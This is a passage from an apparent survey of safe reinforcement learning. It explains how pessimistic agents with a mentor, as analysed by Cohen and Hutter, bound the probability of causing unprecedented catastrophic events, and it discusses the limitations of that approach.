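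These guarantees don't protect the agent from traps, because they only apply from the history it has already reached. An optimist will enter a trap if some environment on its list gives a reward there. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this, and suggest letting a pessimist first remove every action that is disastrous in some environment on the list. In their example, one of two actions leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the pessimist would have to remove both because each leads to hell in some environment.

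### An agent that plans for the worst case and has a mentor

Cohen and Hutter describe another way for a pessimistic agent to learn. Their agent starts with a prior over a countable class of environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each round, it ranks the environments by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. This method needs only a prior and β to define the set, and a higher β makes the agent more cautious.

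A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it can let a mentor act for it. To decide when to do so, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the modeled mentor would do in that environment. The mentor takes over for the round if the result exceeds the agent's own guarantee by more than a random margin, or if that guarantee is 0.

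Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, with probability 1, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to 0. The agent can do better than copying the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half of the time.

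Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and gives no reward from then on. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against μ_E relative to the truth. If β is high enough, μ_E stays on the short list, and any action that causes E has a guarantee of 0. The agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

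(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E.

The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, which goes beyond the trap bandit example. The class of environments only has to contain μ_E. But the bound requires extreme pessimism if μ_E has a low prior probability. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, since this would raise the probability of the true environment and therefore of μ_E.

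The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. An agent cautious enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will also avoid an equally simple unprecedented success, unless the mentor brings it about first.

Cohen and Hutter's results assume that the true environment is in the agent's class and that the mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor. They give no bound on how long the agent needs to match the mentor. The method also takes far too much computation except with very simple classes. Kosoy's delegating agents, discussed in the section on uncertain rewards, have explicit regret bounds but need an advisor that avoids traps. Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold for any mentor, though a careless mentor can still cause the disaster itself.
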